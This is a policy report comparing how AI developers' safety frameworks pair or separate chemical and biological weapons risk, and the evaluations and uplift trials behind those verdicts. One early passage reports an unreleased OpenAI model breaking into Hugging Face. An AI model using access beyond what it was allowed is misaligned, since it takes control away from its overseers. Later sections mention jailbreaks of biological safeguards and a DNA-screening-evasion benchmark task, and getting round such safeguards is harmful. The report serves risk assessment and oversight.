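Grouping also affects when OpenAI may relax its protections. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, the framework allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements "in that capability area". OpenAI must first confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the rival. If the rival's model were dangerous only in chemistry, the wording would still allow looser biological safeguards, because the capability area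 is "Biological and Chemical". The condition about overall risk ought to prevent this, but only if the people applying it assess the two fields separately.

### A framework under revision

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its April 2025 framework. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another, Astra, seemed close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework and connects its safeguards across training and release.

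OpenAI was still using the existing framework in September, when it designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. The announcement, *Path to Astra*, links to the April 2025 version. The company's November document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, groups its safeguards by stage (research, internal use, then public release) rather than by type of weapon.

OpenAI's stated reasons for the rewrite concern hacking, monitoring and models that act without permission. None of them relates to whether chemistry and biology should be grouped together. The company could easily separate the two during the rewrite, since it is reconsidering its thresholds anyway, but it could just as easily leave them together.

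### Why OpenAI's legal document still says CBRN

OpenAI's second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, restores the CBRN label that the company dropped in 2025. The document explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties, and serves as both the framework that California requires large developers to publish and the public summary of OpenAI's safety arrangements under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It uses the label because both sets of rules refer to CBRN. OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, and that it will keep using that framework where its practices exceed what the law requires.

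Under the CBRN heading, the group shrinks as the text becomes more specific.

| Part of the CBRN section | Weapons covered |
|---|---|
| Definition of the risk | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Main safeguards | Biological and chemical |
| Priority in testing | Biological |
| Tier 2: meaningful help to novices | Known biological or chemical threats |
| Tier 3: help to experts with new threats | Any highly dangerous new threat, with a biological agent as the example |
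| Tier 3: production without human help | Biological threats only |

Tier 1, the lowest, is for models that give little advantage over public information, or only minor help to experts. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. The document's heading puts the risks in one group, its middle tier pairs biological and chemical risks, and its top tier mostly concerns biology.

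For radiological and nuclear weapons, OpenAI repeats its argument about classified information and physical barriers and promises more research. But Tier 2 names only biological and chemical threats, so it would not cover a model that gave a novice substantial help with a dirty bomb. A regulator who saw the CBRN heading might wrongly assume that each type of weapon had its own scale.

The company also says that some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has. Similarly, a chemist who does badly on a basic exam probably could not run a difficult synthesis, but a good score does not show that a chemist could. Such tests are most useful for reassurance, and only about the subject they cover.

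### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic took a similar path about a year later. It first issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and keeps a public log of changes to it (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024, it described planned safeguards aimed particularly at CBRN misuse. In March 2025, it added a second CBRN threshold, for models that could substantially improve the weapons work of a moderately resourced state programme.

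Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect in February 2026. By May, a threshold for "novel chemical/biological weapons production" appeared in the log. The two updates in between covered AI research, pauses in development and outside review, so the change from CBRN must have come with the rewrite.

The policy now has two thresholds:

- **CB-1** concerns non-novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then use, chemical and/or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
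- **CB-2** concerns novel weapons, and events with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

Anthropic therefore divides the risk much as OpenAI does, between known weapons and new ones. Neither company divides it into chemical and biological risk. Their approach makes practical sense, because helping a student repeat something known and helping a specialist invent something new call for different tests and probably different safeguards. But a developer could make both divisions, which would give four verdicts instead of two.

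The words "and/or" mean that a model is above the CB-1 threshold if it crosses in chemistry, biology or both. Evidence from one field can therefore justify placing a model above the threshold, but a developer needs evidence from both fields to support a claim that it is below.

Suppose evaluators have tested a model thoroughly in biology and are 95 percent confident that it is below the threshold there, but have done less work on chemistry and are only 80 percent confident. If the two judgements are independent, their confidence that the model is below the threshold in both is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76 percent. If the judgements are related, the figure changes but cannot exceed 80 percent. More biological testing cannot raise that limit, so the next test should be in chemistry. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's High threshold, which a model can reach in either biology or chemistry.

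Once biological results put a model above the paired CB-1 threshold, chemical results cannot change the verdict, so a busy team has little reason to test for chemical risks. But the developer still has to decide how strict its chemical safeguards should be, and this is when chemical results would help most with designing them.

Anthropic revised CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, in version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026. The stated purpose was to "better track the threat model of concern". Because CB-2 excludes nearly all chemical weapons in practice, a model could be excellent at designing new poisons and still fall below it. A finding that a model is below CB-2 is therefore very little evidence about its chemical capabilities. A new poison also does not clearly fit CB-1, which covers weapons that are not novel. A developer could close this gap by stating that any new chemical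 weapon too small for CB-2 counts towards CB-1.

Other changes to Anthropic's policy in 2026 could let outside reviewers ask to see the chemical and biological evidence separately, even though the policy pairs the two. Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that estimate the risk from all the models it has released. Version 3.2 allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, to request outside review of those reports and approve the reviewers.

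### Other developers and public bodies

Amazon and Google DeepMind used pooled thresholds in their 2025 frameworks. Amazon's threshold covers the proliferation of CBRN weapons, and Google DeepMind's covers CBRN uplift. But Amazon's researchers reported a separate result for each domain in their study of attack planning.

Meta's 2025 framework pairs chemical and biological risks, as do two public sources that many governments consult. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, calls its work on the two fields "chem-bio", and the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by an international panel of experts, covers biological and chemical weapons in one section. Neither the institute nor the panel decides whether a company may release a model. They use a joint heading mainly to organise staff or chapters, and can report separate findings under it.

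Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models, is the exception. Its Open Safety Framework lists "Biological Weapons" and "Chemical Weapons" as separate categories. The best practical argument for a joint approach is that one classifier can cover both subjects, as it can for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose users reach the models through the companies' own servers. That argument is weaker for open-weight models, because anyone can download one and run it without the classifier. The developer's main choices come before release: what to leave out of the training data, what to train the model to refuse, and whether to release it at all. Developers exclude different data for each subject, so it helps to know which subject is the problem.

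| Document | Grouping | Wording, with the stated reason where there is one |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Pooled | CBRN; "operational efficiencies" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Paired | "Biological and Chemical"; nuclear work needs classified information and faces physical barriers |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Pooled heading, paired middle tier | CBRN; written to meet legal duties |
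| Anthropic, version 2.1, March 2025 | Pooled | CBRN, with an added threshold for state programmes |
| Anthropic, version 3.3, May 2026 | Paired | Non-novel and novel chemical/biological weapons; revised to fit the threat model better |
| Amazon, 2025 | Pooled | CBRN weapons proliferation |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Pooled | CBRN uplift |
| Meta, 2025 | Paired | Chemical and biological risks |
| Reflection AI, Open Safety Framework | Split | "Biological Weapons" and "Chemical Weapons" |
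| EU code of practice, 2025 | Pooled | CBRN attacks or accidents |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Pooled | Expert-level assistance with a CBRN weapon |

The pooled and paired groups each have several members, and only one company in the table separates biological from chemical risks. The popularity of pairing is weak evidence that it is right, because the companies borrow from one another. OpenAI acknowledges that its criteria were influenced by Meta's framework and its reports by Anthropic's policy. Several similar policies may therefore reflect one early decision that others found convenient.

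### Whether the law prevents separate testing

The European Union's code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It names four risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI uses the same four headings in its legal document. The code describes CBRN risk as enabling attacks or accidents, by making them easier for malicious actors or increasing their impact. This definition covers every stage from design to use, but it does not require a single test or score for all four types of weapon.

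The American statutes group the risks differently. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as alternatives, so a chemical weapon alone is enough. A developer who has tested only biology therefore has no evidence about chemical weapons, which the statutes also name. No one can apply the laws' conditions about expert-level assistance and publicly accessible information to CBRN in general, because the public literature on industrial chemicals is very different from the literature on viruses, and an expert in one would be a novice in the other.

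Laws that group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks together still let developers test and report on each risk separately, and the laws' conditions are easier to apply when developers do so. OpenAI already satisfies one CBRN law with tiers that name only biological and chemical threats. If regulators accept that narrower grouping, they have no obvious reason to reject a separate tier for chemical threats.

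The laws do not require developers to assess biological and chemical risks separately. A company can publish one CBRN section that describes its biological tests in detail and says little about the rest. California's disclosure rule makes information available to officials and the public, but largely lets the company choose which tests to run. A regulator could get chemical results without a new legal category by asking each developer to state, for every type of weapon named in the definition, which tests it ran and what it concluded, or that it ran none.

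## What is tested in biology and what is tested in chemistry

Developers probably run many more tests for biological weapons risks than for chemical ones. In chemistry, evaluators mainly use question sets and refusal tests, whereas in biology they have also watched people work in a laboratory with a model's help. Critics say that a joint label for biological and chemical risks hides this imbalance and leaves chemical weapons largely untested. The published record supports a milder version of this criticism, since evaluators do test models in chemistry.

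### The case for distinct chemical tests

In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, a TIME essay, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that AI companies and their advisers focus too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and give less attention to states, organised groups, chemical weapons, improvised explosives and biological agents that do not spread between people. They want separate tests for chemical and biological weapons because making and using sarin involves entirely different technical steps from making and using a virus. They also say that some companies publish tests of whether a model could help cause a pandemic, but do not detail whether it could help with a chemical or explosive attack.

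In addition to more tests, they propose partnerships between security-cleared staff from companies and governments, because companies lack classified intelligence about attackers and governments don't have the companies' data on suspicious use. These partnerships could also help evaluators choose realistic chemical scenarios.

The essay also warns that someone who explores a chemical attack with AI today may be rehearsing for a biological one. Aum Shinrikyo pursued both kinds of weapon, but it moved from biology towards chemistry, so its history does not support this warning. The essay's argument does not depend on the warning, because a chemical attack could kill many people even if it led to nothing worse. A bigger weakness is that the essay names no company and reviews no test results.

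One chemist who works on AI evaluations complains instead that chemical tests can end up centred on lists of dangerous substances. A model can identify a compound as toxic by repeating a fact from a safety database, whereas planning a synthesis, working out why a reaction failed or helping someone increase production takes skill that applies to many substances. The danger of a chemical also depends on its quantity, its form and how people are exposed to it, so little can be judged from its name alone. If most people who write "chem-bio" tests trained as biologists, they may miss problems that a chemist would recognise. The chemist would keep the joint field for its shared methods, but would stop assuming that biological work covers chemistry.

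These complaints need different remedies. A developer could meet Hersman and Nelson's demand for distinct tests with a long quiz on nerve agents, but that would not satisfy the chemist. Testing skills is the better approach, because no list could include every dangerous substance. But it makes results harder to interpret. Drug companies pay for models that can plan a synthesis or fix a failed reaction, so a high score may show only that a model is good at chemistry. Evaluators then need evidence about what a would-be attacker could do with that skill.

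### Questions, troubleshooting and agent tasks

Evaluations in both fields often start with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions written by specialists. It has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, but leave out anything too sensitive to publish.

Amazon used both sets to test its Nova Premier model, according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025). It also ran two biology-only tests: LAB-Bench, on skills used in biological research, and BioLP-Bench, on finding and correcting mistakes in laboratory protocols. For a later model, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes an additional chemical test, which uses images that subject specialists collected. Amazon also combines its automated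 tests, including the chemical ones, with studies of people.

Other evaluators have gone further with automated tests of chemistry. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports five such tests separately from its biology tests. Three measure knowledge, including the ability to predict whether a molecule is toxic, and two measure refusals. All the frontier models scored well above the human expert baseline of 43.3 percent on WMDP's chemistry questions, so that test can no longer provide reassurance about leading models. Most models also failed to refuse dangerous chemical requests appropriately.

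The UK AI Security Institute tests biology and chemistry with more than 280 open-ended questions each, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025. Human specialists scored 38 percent in biology and 48 percent in chemistry. By 2025, the best model had scored about 60 percent higher than the biologists, which works out to roughly 61 percent of the available marks. The institute described performance in chemistry as "quickly catching up".

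The institute also groups together biology and chemistry questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Specialists scored 44 percent on these in biology and 38 percent in chemistry. The institute says that the most advanced models score almost 90 percent higher than human experts at troubleshooting, but it cites only the biology score of 44 percent beside this claim, so the claim probably does not cover chemistry.

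The imbalance grows as the tests become more like real work. The institute asks models to write full laboratory protocols in both fields, and they first produced feasible ones in late 2024. It then confirmed in a laboratory that some protocols could work, but it describes this as a check on biology protocols. The institute's example of a task for AI agents is also biological. These agents are models that use software tools to complete several steps unaided, and they had to design a plasmid, a small circle of DNA used in genetic engineering. They could find the right sequences in online databases but struggled to finish the design.

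SecureBio's Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench) adds tests of three biological tasks, which are writing code for laboratory robots, designing DNA fragments, and Screening Evasion, which concerns DNA-order screening. Every agent in the original study outperformed the median human expert on all three. Chemistry also has an agent benchmark, *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* (2026), which covers attacks and defences involving agents that work in chemistry and materials science.

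Chemistry has many refusal tests. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) describes ChemSafetyBench, which uses more than 30,000 samples to test how responsibly models handle hazardous chemical knowledge. The survey describes safety as more central to chemistry benchmarks than to those in mathematics or physics. But refusal tests do not measure how much a model's answer would help someone misuse chemicals.

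| Type of test | Examples in biology | Examples in chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | WMDP (1,273 questions); AI Security Institute question set | WMDP (408 questions); AI Security Institute question set |
| Troubleshooting | BioLP-Bench; AI Security Institute questions | AI Security Institute questions |
| Agent tasks | Plasmid design; ABC-Bench | *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* |
| Refusals | BioTIER; RefusalBench | ChemSafetyBench |

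Protections also seem to be weaker outside biology. The AI Security Institute looks for "jailbreaks", ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find one in a test of biological safeguards, and more than seven hours in a similar test of a model released six months later. The institute has often found jailbreaks much more easily for other kinds of misuse. This is a reason to test chemical safeguards directly, but it doesn't prove they are weak, because the institute does not say how chemistry compares with the other kinds.

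### Planning studies and laboratory trials

A model can answer difficult questions and still be little help to the person asking them. The UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, described human uplift studies as the gold standard for measuring how helpful a model is, but noted that they are slow and expensive.

In one of its own studies, non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus, some with a model and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20 percent had succeeded with the internet alone, for example, about 54 percent would have succeeded with the model.

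*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage on eight sets of biological questions and computer tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them. The assisted novices beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score, but did worse than the models alone, so they evidently failed to get, or to use, some of what the models could offer.

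The effect almost disappeared when people had to do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

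Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together modelled how a scientist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers gave them goals but no protocols, and participants chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Independent assessors judged the results without knowing who had used a model.

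The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with the models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) did so, a difference well within what chance would produce. On growing cells alone, 68.8 percent succeeded with the models and 55.3 percent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, but that result is weaker because the analysis excludes everyone who dropped out.

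Other results also suggested a modest benefit. People with models got further in 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a combined analysis that they decided on after the trial, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62. The models had particular trouble with DNA assembly, often suggesting incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

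So few people finished the central tasks that the trial could have missed even a large effect. By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6 percent. The models also date from mid-2025, and newer ones might do better. The trial is good evidence that models with high benchmark scores did not give novices a virologist's skills that summer, but it is much weaker evidence about current models or about people with more training.

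*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Employees with no laboratory experience tried to make a common bacterium produce a harmless marker, using either an AI model or only the internet. This trial, Anthropic's eight-person pilot and the trial by Hong and colleagues all concern biology, so they don't show how much a model would help a novice with chemical synthesis.

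A chemical counterpart would be possible without involving weapons. Volunteers could attempt a harmless multi-step synthesis, and assessors who did not know which volunteers had used a model could check the product's identity and purity. The hard part would be choosing a compound whose synthesis is difficult for the same reasons as a chemical weapon's but teaches participants nothing about making one.

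### What developers have to report

Outsiders can see an imbalance between the fields only if developers describe their tests. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for these descriptions after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. They began with chemical and biological benchmarks partly because these risks are well studied and there seems to be more agreement about their thresholds than about those for many other risks.

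Two of the standard's 28 criteria would be especially useful for telling chemical evidence from biological. Under the first, a developer states which threat each test is meant to assess, including the type of attacker and the ability of concern. Under the second, the developer states which scores would count as strong evidence that the model has or lacks that ability. A developer who followed both would have to report a virology quiz as evidence about viruses rather than chemicals.

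However, the standard covers only how well a developer describes the tests it chose to run. A report on six biology benchmarks and no chemistry could meet every criterion. Even the sample text that McCaslin and colleagues give as an example of good practice concerns a "novice bioweapons uplift threat model". They acknowledge these limits and warn against using the standard to decide whether a model is safe. A small addition to the standard would help. Developers that report under a "ChemBio" heading could state which tests cover each field, and say if either field has none.

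*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its key lists 12 benchmarks or versions of benchmarks, and only WMDP, which Google DeepMind used, has a part named for chemistry. Most of the others have names that refer to virology, bioweapons or biological research. This only partly supports Hersman and Nelson, because the review left out expert red-teaming and studies of people, which the companies may have used to examine chemistry, and all three have released newer models since.

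### Two verdicts on one model

In 2026 Reflection AI rated its Beam model separately for biological and chemical weapons. Both ratings were "Limited", but the evidence behind them is very different.

For biology, Reflection used seven automated tests and a trial with 20 people. For chemistry, it published one result, from WMDP's multiple-choice questions.

| Test | Size | Beam's result | Score for human specialists |
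|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 questions | 48.5% correct | 33% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 questions | 37.9% correct | 14% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 107 questions | 52% correct | 21.1% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 questions | 61% correct | 31% |
| ABC-Bench, Fragment Design | 10 tasks | 82.1% of attempts passed | Not given |
| ABC-Bench, Screening Evasion | 10 tasks | 27.9% average score | Not given |
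| BioTIER | 542 prompts | 64.6% of dangerous requests refused | Does not apply |
| **WMDP, chemistry** | 408 questions | 62.4% correct | Not given |

Beam beat the specialists on all four biology question sets and had the highest score of the 13 models tested on the set about human pathogens. Because those results alone would not justify a reassuring verdict, Reflection also relied on refusals, the trial and a comparison with other models that anyone can download.

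The trial was a weak test. Ten people using Beam and ten using a rival model, Kimi K3, had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous influenza virus. None had a background in science or technology, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, as did eight of the ten Kimi users. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's total. No group used only a search engine, so the trial could not measure uplift over ordinary tools. The groups were also too small to rule out occasional success. If a model enabled one novice in ten to write a good plan, a group of ten would still contain no successes about 35 percent of the time.

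Reflection acknowledges most of these problems and says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. It mentions those trials only when discussing biology.

The chemical result is even weaker because of how Reflection obtained it. In the biology question sets, Beam could reason at length before answering. In the chemistry test, the evaluators took whichever of the letters A to D the model considered most probable as the next piece of text, without letting it write an answer. This is a legitimate way to score a quiz and takes little compute, but it may understate what a reasoning model can do when it has time to work through a problem.

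The format of a test can also hide differences between models. In a virology example from Reed and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59 percent when they had to pick a single correct answer. When they had to identify every correct statement, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. The biology questions in the Beam assessment mostly used the harder format, while the chemistry questions used the easier one.

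A score of 62.4 percent on four-option questions is about what a model would get if it knew half the answers and guessed the rest. With 408 questions, the margin of error is only about five percentage points either way. It matters more whether the quiz measures anything close to helping with an attack, and adding questions of the same kind would not resolve that uncertainty. Reflection says that a higher score does not demonstrate an operational ability to make chemical weapons. By the same logic, a middling score does not demonstrate that the ability is absent, especially as 62.4 percent is well above the 43.3 percent that human experts scored in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*.

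The company says it interprets the quiz alongside tests of refusals and harmful assistance, and it cites an outside evaluation. But its assessment of chemical weapons gives no separate results for chemistry from any of these.

"Limited" means only that Beam adds no material risk beyond comparable open models, and a developer needs less evidence to claim that than to claim the model is harmless. Beam's chemistry score is towards the lower end of a range from 58.6 to 78.2 percent, which fits the rating. But a quiz can show only that Beam knows about as much chemistry as comparable models, and two models with similar scores could differ greatly in how well they help someone troubleshoot a failed synthesis.

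Such a score should change anyone's estimate of the risk very little. In an invented example, one in ten comparable models would add a serious chemical risk, and 70 percent of those models and 90 percent of the others would score within the usual range on the quiz. A score in that range would lower the chance of serious risk from 10 percent to about 8. If the developer then ran a good study of people, which only 20 percent of the risky models but 90 percent of the others would pass, a pass would lower the chance to about 2 percent. Like the quiz, any test that safe and dangerous models pass at similar rates provides little evidence about risk.

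A separate chemical verdict is still useful when the evidence is this thin, because it lets readers see how thin it is. Under a joint "chem-bio" heading, eight pieces of biological evidence would have made the chemical conclusion look better supported than it was. But the identical ratings are also misleading, because they hide the difference in evidence. Reflection could have avoided this by publishing the strength of the evidence with each verdict, for example "Limited, based on a knowledge test only".

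### Whether the imbalance is deliberate

Developers can reply that they test biology more because they have decided it matters more. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they prioritize biology, and the severity of a pandemic makes this a reasonable way to divide a limited budget.

The cost of laboratory trials strengthens the reply. The 153 people in Hong and colleagues' trial would have spent a combined total of almost 24,000 hours in the laboratory if they had all attended every session. A developer who could afford only one trial of that size would have good reason to choose a biological one. Hersman and Nelson's call to rebalance testing towards more probable attacks does not establish how much of the money should move.

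But cost doesn't justify skipping the cheaper tests. The AI Security Institute has shown that evaluators can write open-ended chemistry questions, collect scores from specialists and test troubleshooting separately. Chemists could also review a sample of a model's longer answers, which requires no volunteers or laboratory. These methods would test skills rather than recall, as the chemist who objects to lists of substances wants.

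Giving biology priority also does not justify equal confidence in the biology and chemistry conclusions. A developer that chooses to test chemistry lightly can say so and set a score that would trigger closer testing. It might start with a knowledge test, add troubleshooting tests and expert review if the model outperforms specialists, and run a study with human participants only if those results are worrying. By 2025, leading models had already met the condition for the second stage in chemistry.

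## Whether a biological result can stand in for a chemical one

In a footnote to its April 2025 framework, OpenAI makes biological evaluations a proxy for chemical ones. It promises safeguards against both kinds of threat, but says it will prioritize biological evaluations and use them as "indicators for High and Critical capabilities for the category". That category, "Biological and Chemical", covers both, so OpenAI can conclude that a model is below the threshold for chemical weapons because it did poorly on biological evaluations. OpenAI may drop the footnote, since it was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But any developer with more biologists than chemists has a reason to use the same shortcut.

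### What the proxy assumes

A model reaches High in the joint category if it gives novices enough help with either biological or chemical threats. If it crosses in biology, the joint verdict is correct whatever its chemistry is like. The proxy fails only when a model is over the line in chemistry and under it in biology. Developers usually release a series of increasingly capable models. If B is the point in the series at which models cross in biology, and C the point at which they cross in chemistry, the proxy is safe when

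B ≤ C.

A biological result can stand in for a chemical one only if models cross the biological threshold no later than the chemical one. OpenAI justifies the proxy by the "higher potential severity" of biological threats, but the number of people an attack could kill doesn't determine which threshold a model crosses first. That depends on what the model can help someone do. Suppose that one model in five is over the chemical threshold, and that three-quarters of those are over the biological one too. The proxy then misses the remaining quarter, or 5 percent of all models, and it would miss the same 5 percent if pandemics were ten times as deadly.

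Overlooking a chemical danger would probably lead to fewer deaths than overlooking a pandemic one, so a developer might accept that risk to save money on tests. That choice is defensible, but it is not evidence that the model is below the chemical threshold.

The severity argument also fits the High threshold badly. OpenAI describes the risk at that level as a rise in the "likelihood and frequency" of biological or chemical terror events involving known threats. Attackers have used chemical weapons far more often than biological ones, so if frequency is the concern, it would make more sense to watch chemistry. The argument fits the Critical threshold better, because one of the two ways to reach it covers only biological threats and OpenAI's example for the other is a biological agent.

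Fear of a pandemic could still make a biological result a safer proxy for a chemical one. A developer who worries most about biology may set a low threshold for biological capability, or treat a model as having crossed it when the evidence is unclear, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. The lower the threshold, the more likely a model is to reach it before becoming dangerous in chemistry. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, recommends a "safety buffer" to allow for abilities that the tests failed to bring out. OpenAI could widen such a buffer to cover chemistry. But to choose its size, the company would need to know how far a model's chemical abilities can exceed its biological ones, which it can learn only by testing both.

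The commentary also points out that the High threshold does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. This makes it hard to check which field's threshold a model crosses first. If a model helped 2 percent of novices with a chemical threat and 1 percent with a biological one, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether it had crossed the threshold in both fields, one or neither.

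Under OpenAI's procedures, its Safety Advisory Group could check the proxy by ordering a deeper study of chemistry. But if a model stays below the preset scores on the automated tests, the group may decide that it is not High and recommend nothing more. When those tests cover only biology, their results give the group no reason to investigate a model whose dangers are purely chemical.

For models that OpenAI already treats as High, crossing the threshold in chemistry would not change the label. Whether a biological result can stand in for a chemical one matters more for smaller models that are still below the threshold in biology, and for anyone deciding how strong the chemical part of the safeguards should be.

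### The Amazon and Nemesys study

Experiments are needed to show whether chemical and biological abilities diverge, and very few have measured both. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies of uplift with human participants. Nine dealt only or mainly with biology, and the tenth mixed the domains. Their own study, which Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights published in July 2026, is the best evidence available because it tested all four domains with the same procedure.

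The paper reports 527 participants, although its group sizes add up to 531. Each person worked on one domain, in one of three groups. One group used only a search engine, another had the model from the start, and a crossover group added the model on the second day.

Eleven of the twelve groups had 42 to 49 people. The first day lasted six hours and the second four. The model had a false name so that participants could not tell which company had made it. The chemical, biological and radiological exercises involved the same kind of lone attacker, with the same budget, targeting a large public event. The nuclear exercise involved a smuggler with ten times the budget.

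At least two technical and two operational experts graded each plan, without knowing whether its author had used the model. If their scores were far apart, the organisers brought in another expert. Graders judged each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, so an unworkable production plan did not lower the grade for delivery. The paper's total of 67 experts is 11 fewer than the sum of the 46 technical and 32 operational experts it lists. The figures would agree if 11 people graded both the radiological and nuclear plans, and according to the paper those two panels largely overlapped.

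The team counted uplift as material only if the gain was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons and was at least a tenth of the scale. A measure had to meet both criteria for written plans and for revised plans.

The team collected other evidence on the plans that people made with the model's help. Experts rated the model's instruction on a four-level scale, from far below an expert's to better than an expert's. They also estimated each plan's chance of delivering its agent and its chance of causing mass casualties. The team compared these estimates with minimum levels derived from past plots.

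| Result | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans made with the model | 90 | 94 | 78 | 91 |
| Instruction rated expert-level or better | 69% | 19% | 68% | 26% |
| Material uplift | No | No | Yes | No |
| Estimated chance of delivery (bar) | 11% (55%) | 7% (26%) | 23% (7%) | 8% (17%) |
| Estimated chance of mass casualties (bar) | 11% (3%) | 2.6% (4%) | 21% (2%) | Not assessed |

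The model taught chemistry and radiological subjects at an expert level about equally often, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. The two measures can differ because a model may explain chemistry as well as a professor and still add little to what people can find online.

In chemistry, the model improved the operational side of plans when people revised an existing one, but it did not improve the science. The operational gain came close to the standard for material uplift. The estimated chance of mass casualties was above its threshold, while the estimated chance of delivery was far below its own. In biology, neither estimate reached its threshold, and the team found biological uplift the least worrying of the four. It concluded that "each domain must be evaluated independently."

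### How far to trust the comparison

The bars are a poor guide to which domain is most dangerous, because a model has to do more to cause concern in domains where past attackers succeeded more often. Of the 387 chemical plots in START's database that were apparently meant to release an agent, 214 ended in its use, which set the delivery bar at 55 percent. Only 3 of 42 radiological plots did, which set that bar at 7 percent. The chemical plans scored 11 percent on delivery and would have passed the radiological bar, while the radiological plans would have failed the chemical one.

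Of the 387 chemical plots, 11 reached 100 casualties, which gives the 3 percent bar for mass casualties. No biological plot reached 100, so the team used the four that reached ten to set an upper bound. The chemical and biological bars therefore look similar but describe attacks of different sizes.

The experts' estimates also have problems. Each figure in the table is the lower of two averages, one from technical experts and one from operational experts. The technical experts in chemistry gave the same 11 percent for delivery and for mass casualties, which implies that nearly every successful release would harm at least 100 people. In START's record, only about 5 percent of chemical uses (11 of 214) harmed that many. The exercise aimed at a crowd, which explains some of the difference, but the experts probably overestimated the casualties. They also estimated how well the assisted plans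 would work, so their figures do not show how much the model contributed.

Comparing the two panels is more informative. Operational experts put the chance of delivery at 23 percent for chemical plans and 25 percent for both biological and radiological ones. Technical experts put it at 11 percent for chemical plans, 7 percent for biological ones and 23 percent for radiological ones. One would expect this pattern if secrecy and organisation are much the same task for any weapon while the science differs, but also if a shared panel of operational experts graded everything in a similar way.

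The same doubt affects the most striking result, the 50-point gap in expert-level instruction between chemistry and biology. With about 90 plans in each field, the margin of error is about 12 points, so chance can't explain the gap. But chemists graded the chemistry plans and biologists graded the biology plans. If biologists are stricter about what counts as expert-level, part of the gap comes from the graders. Each field was also tested with only one agent and one scenario, and had its own entry requirements for participants. A future study could ask people qualified in both fields, such as biochemists, to grade a sample of plans from each.

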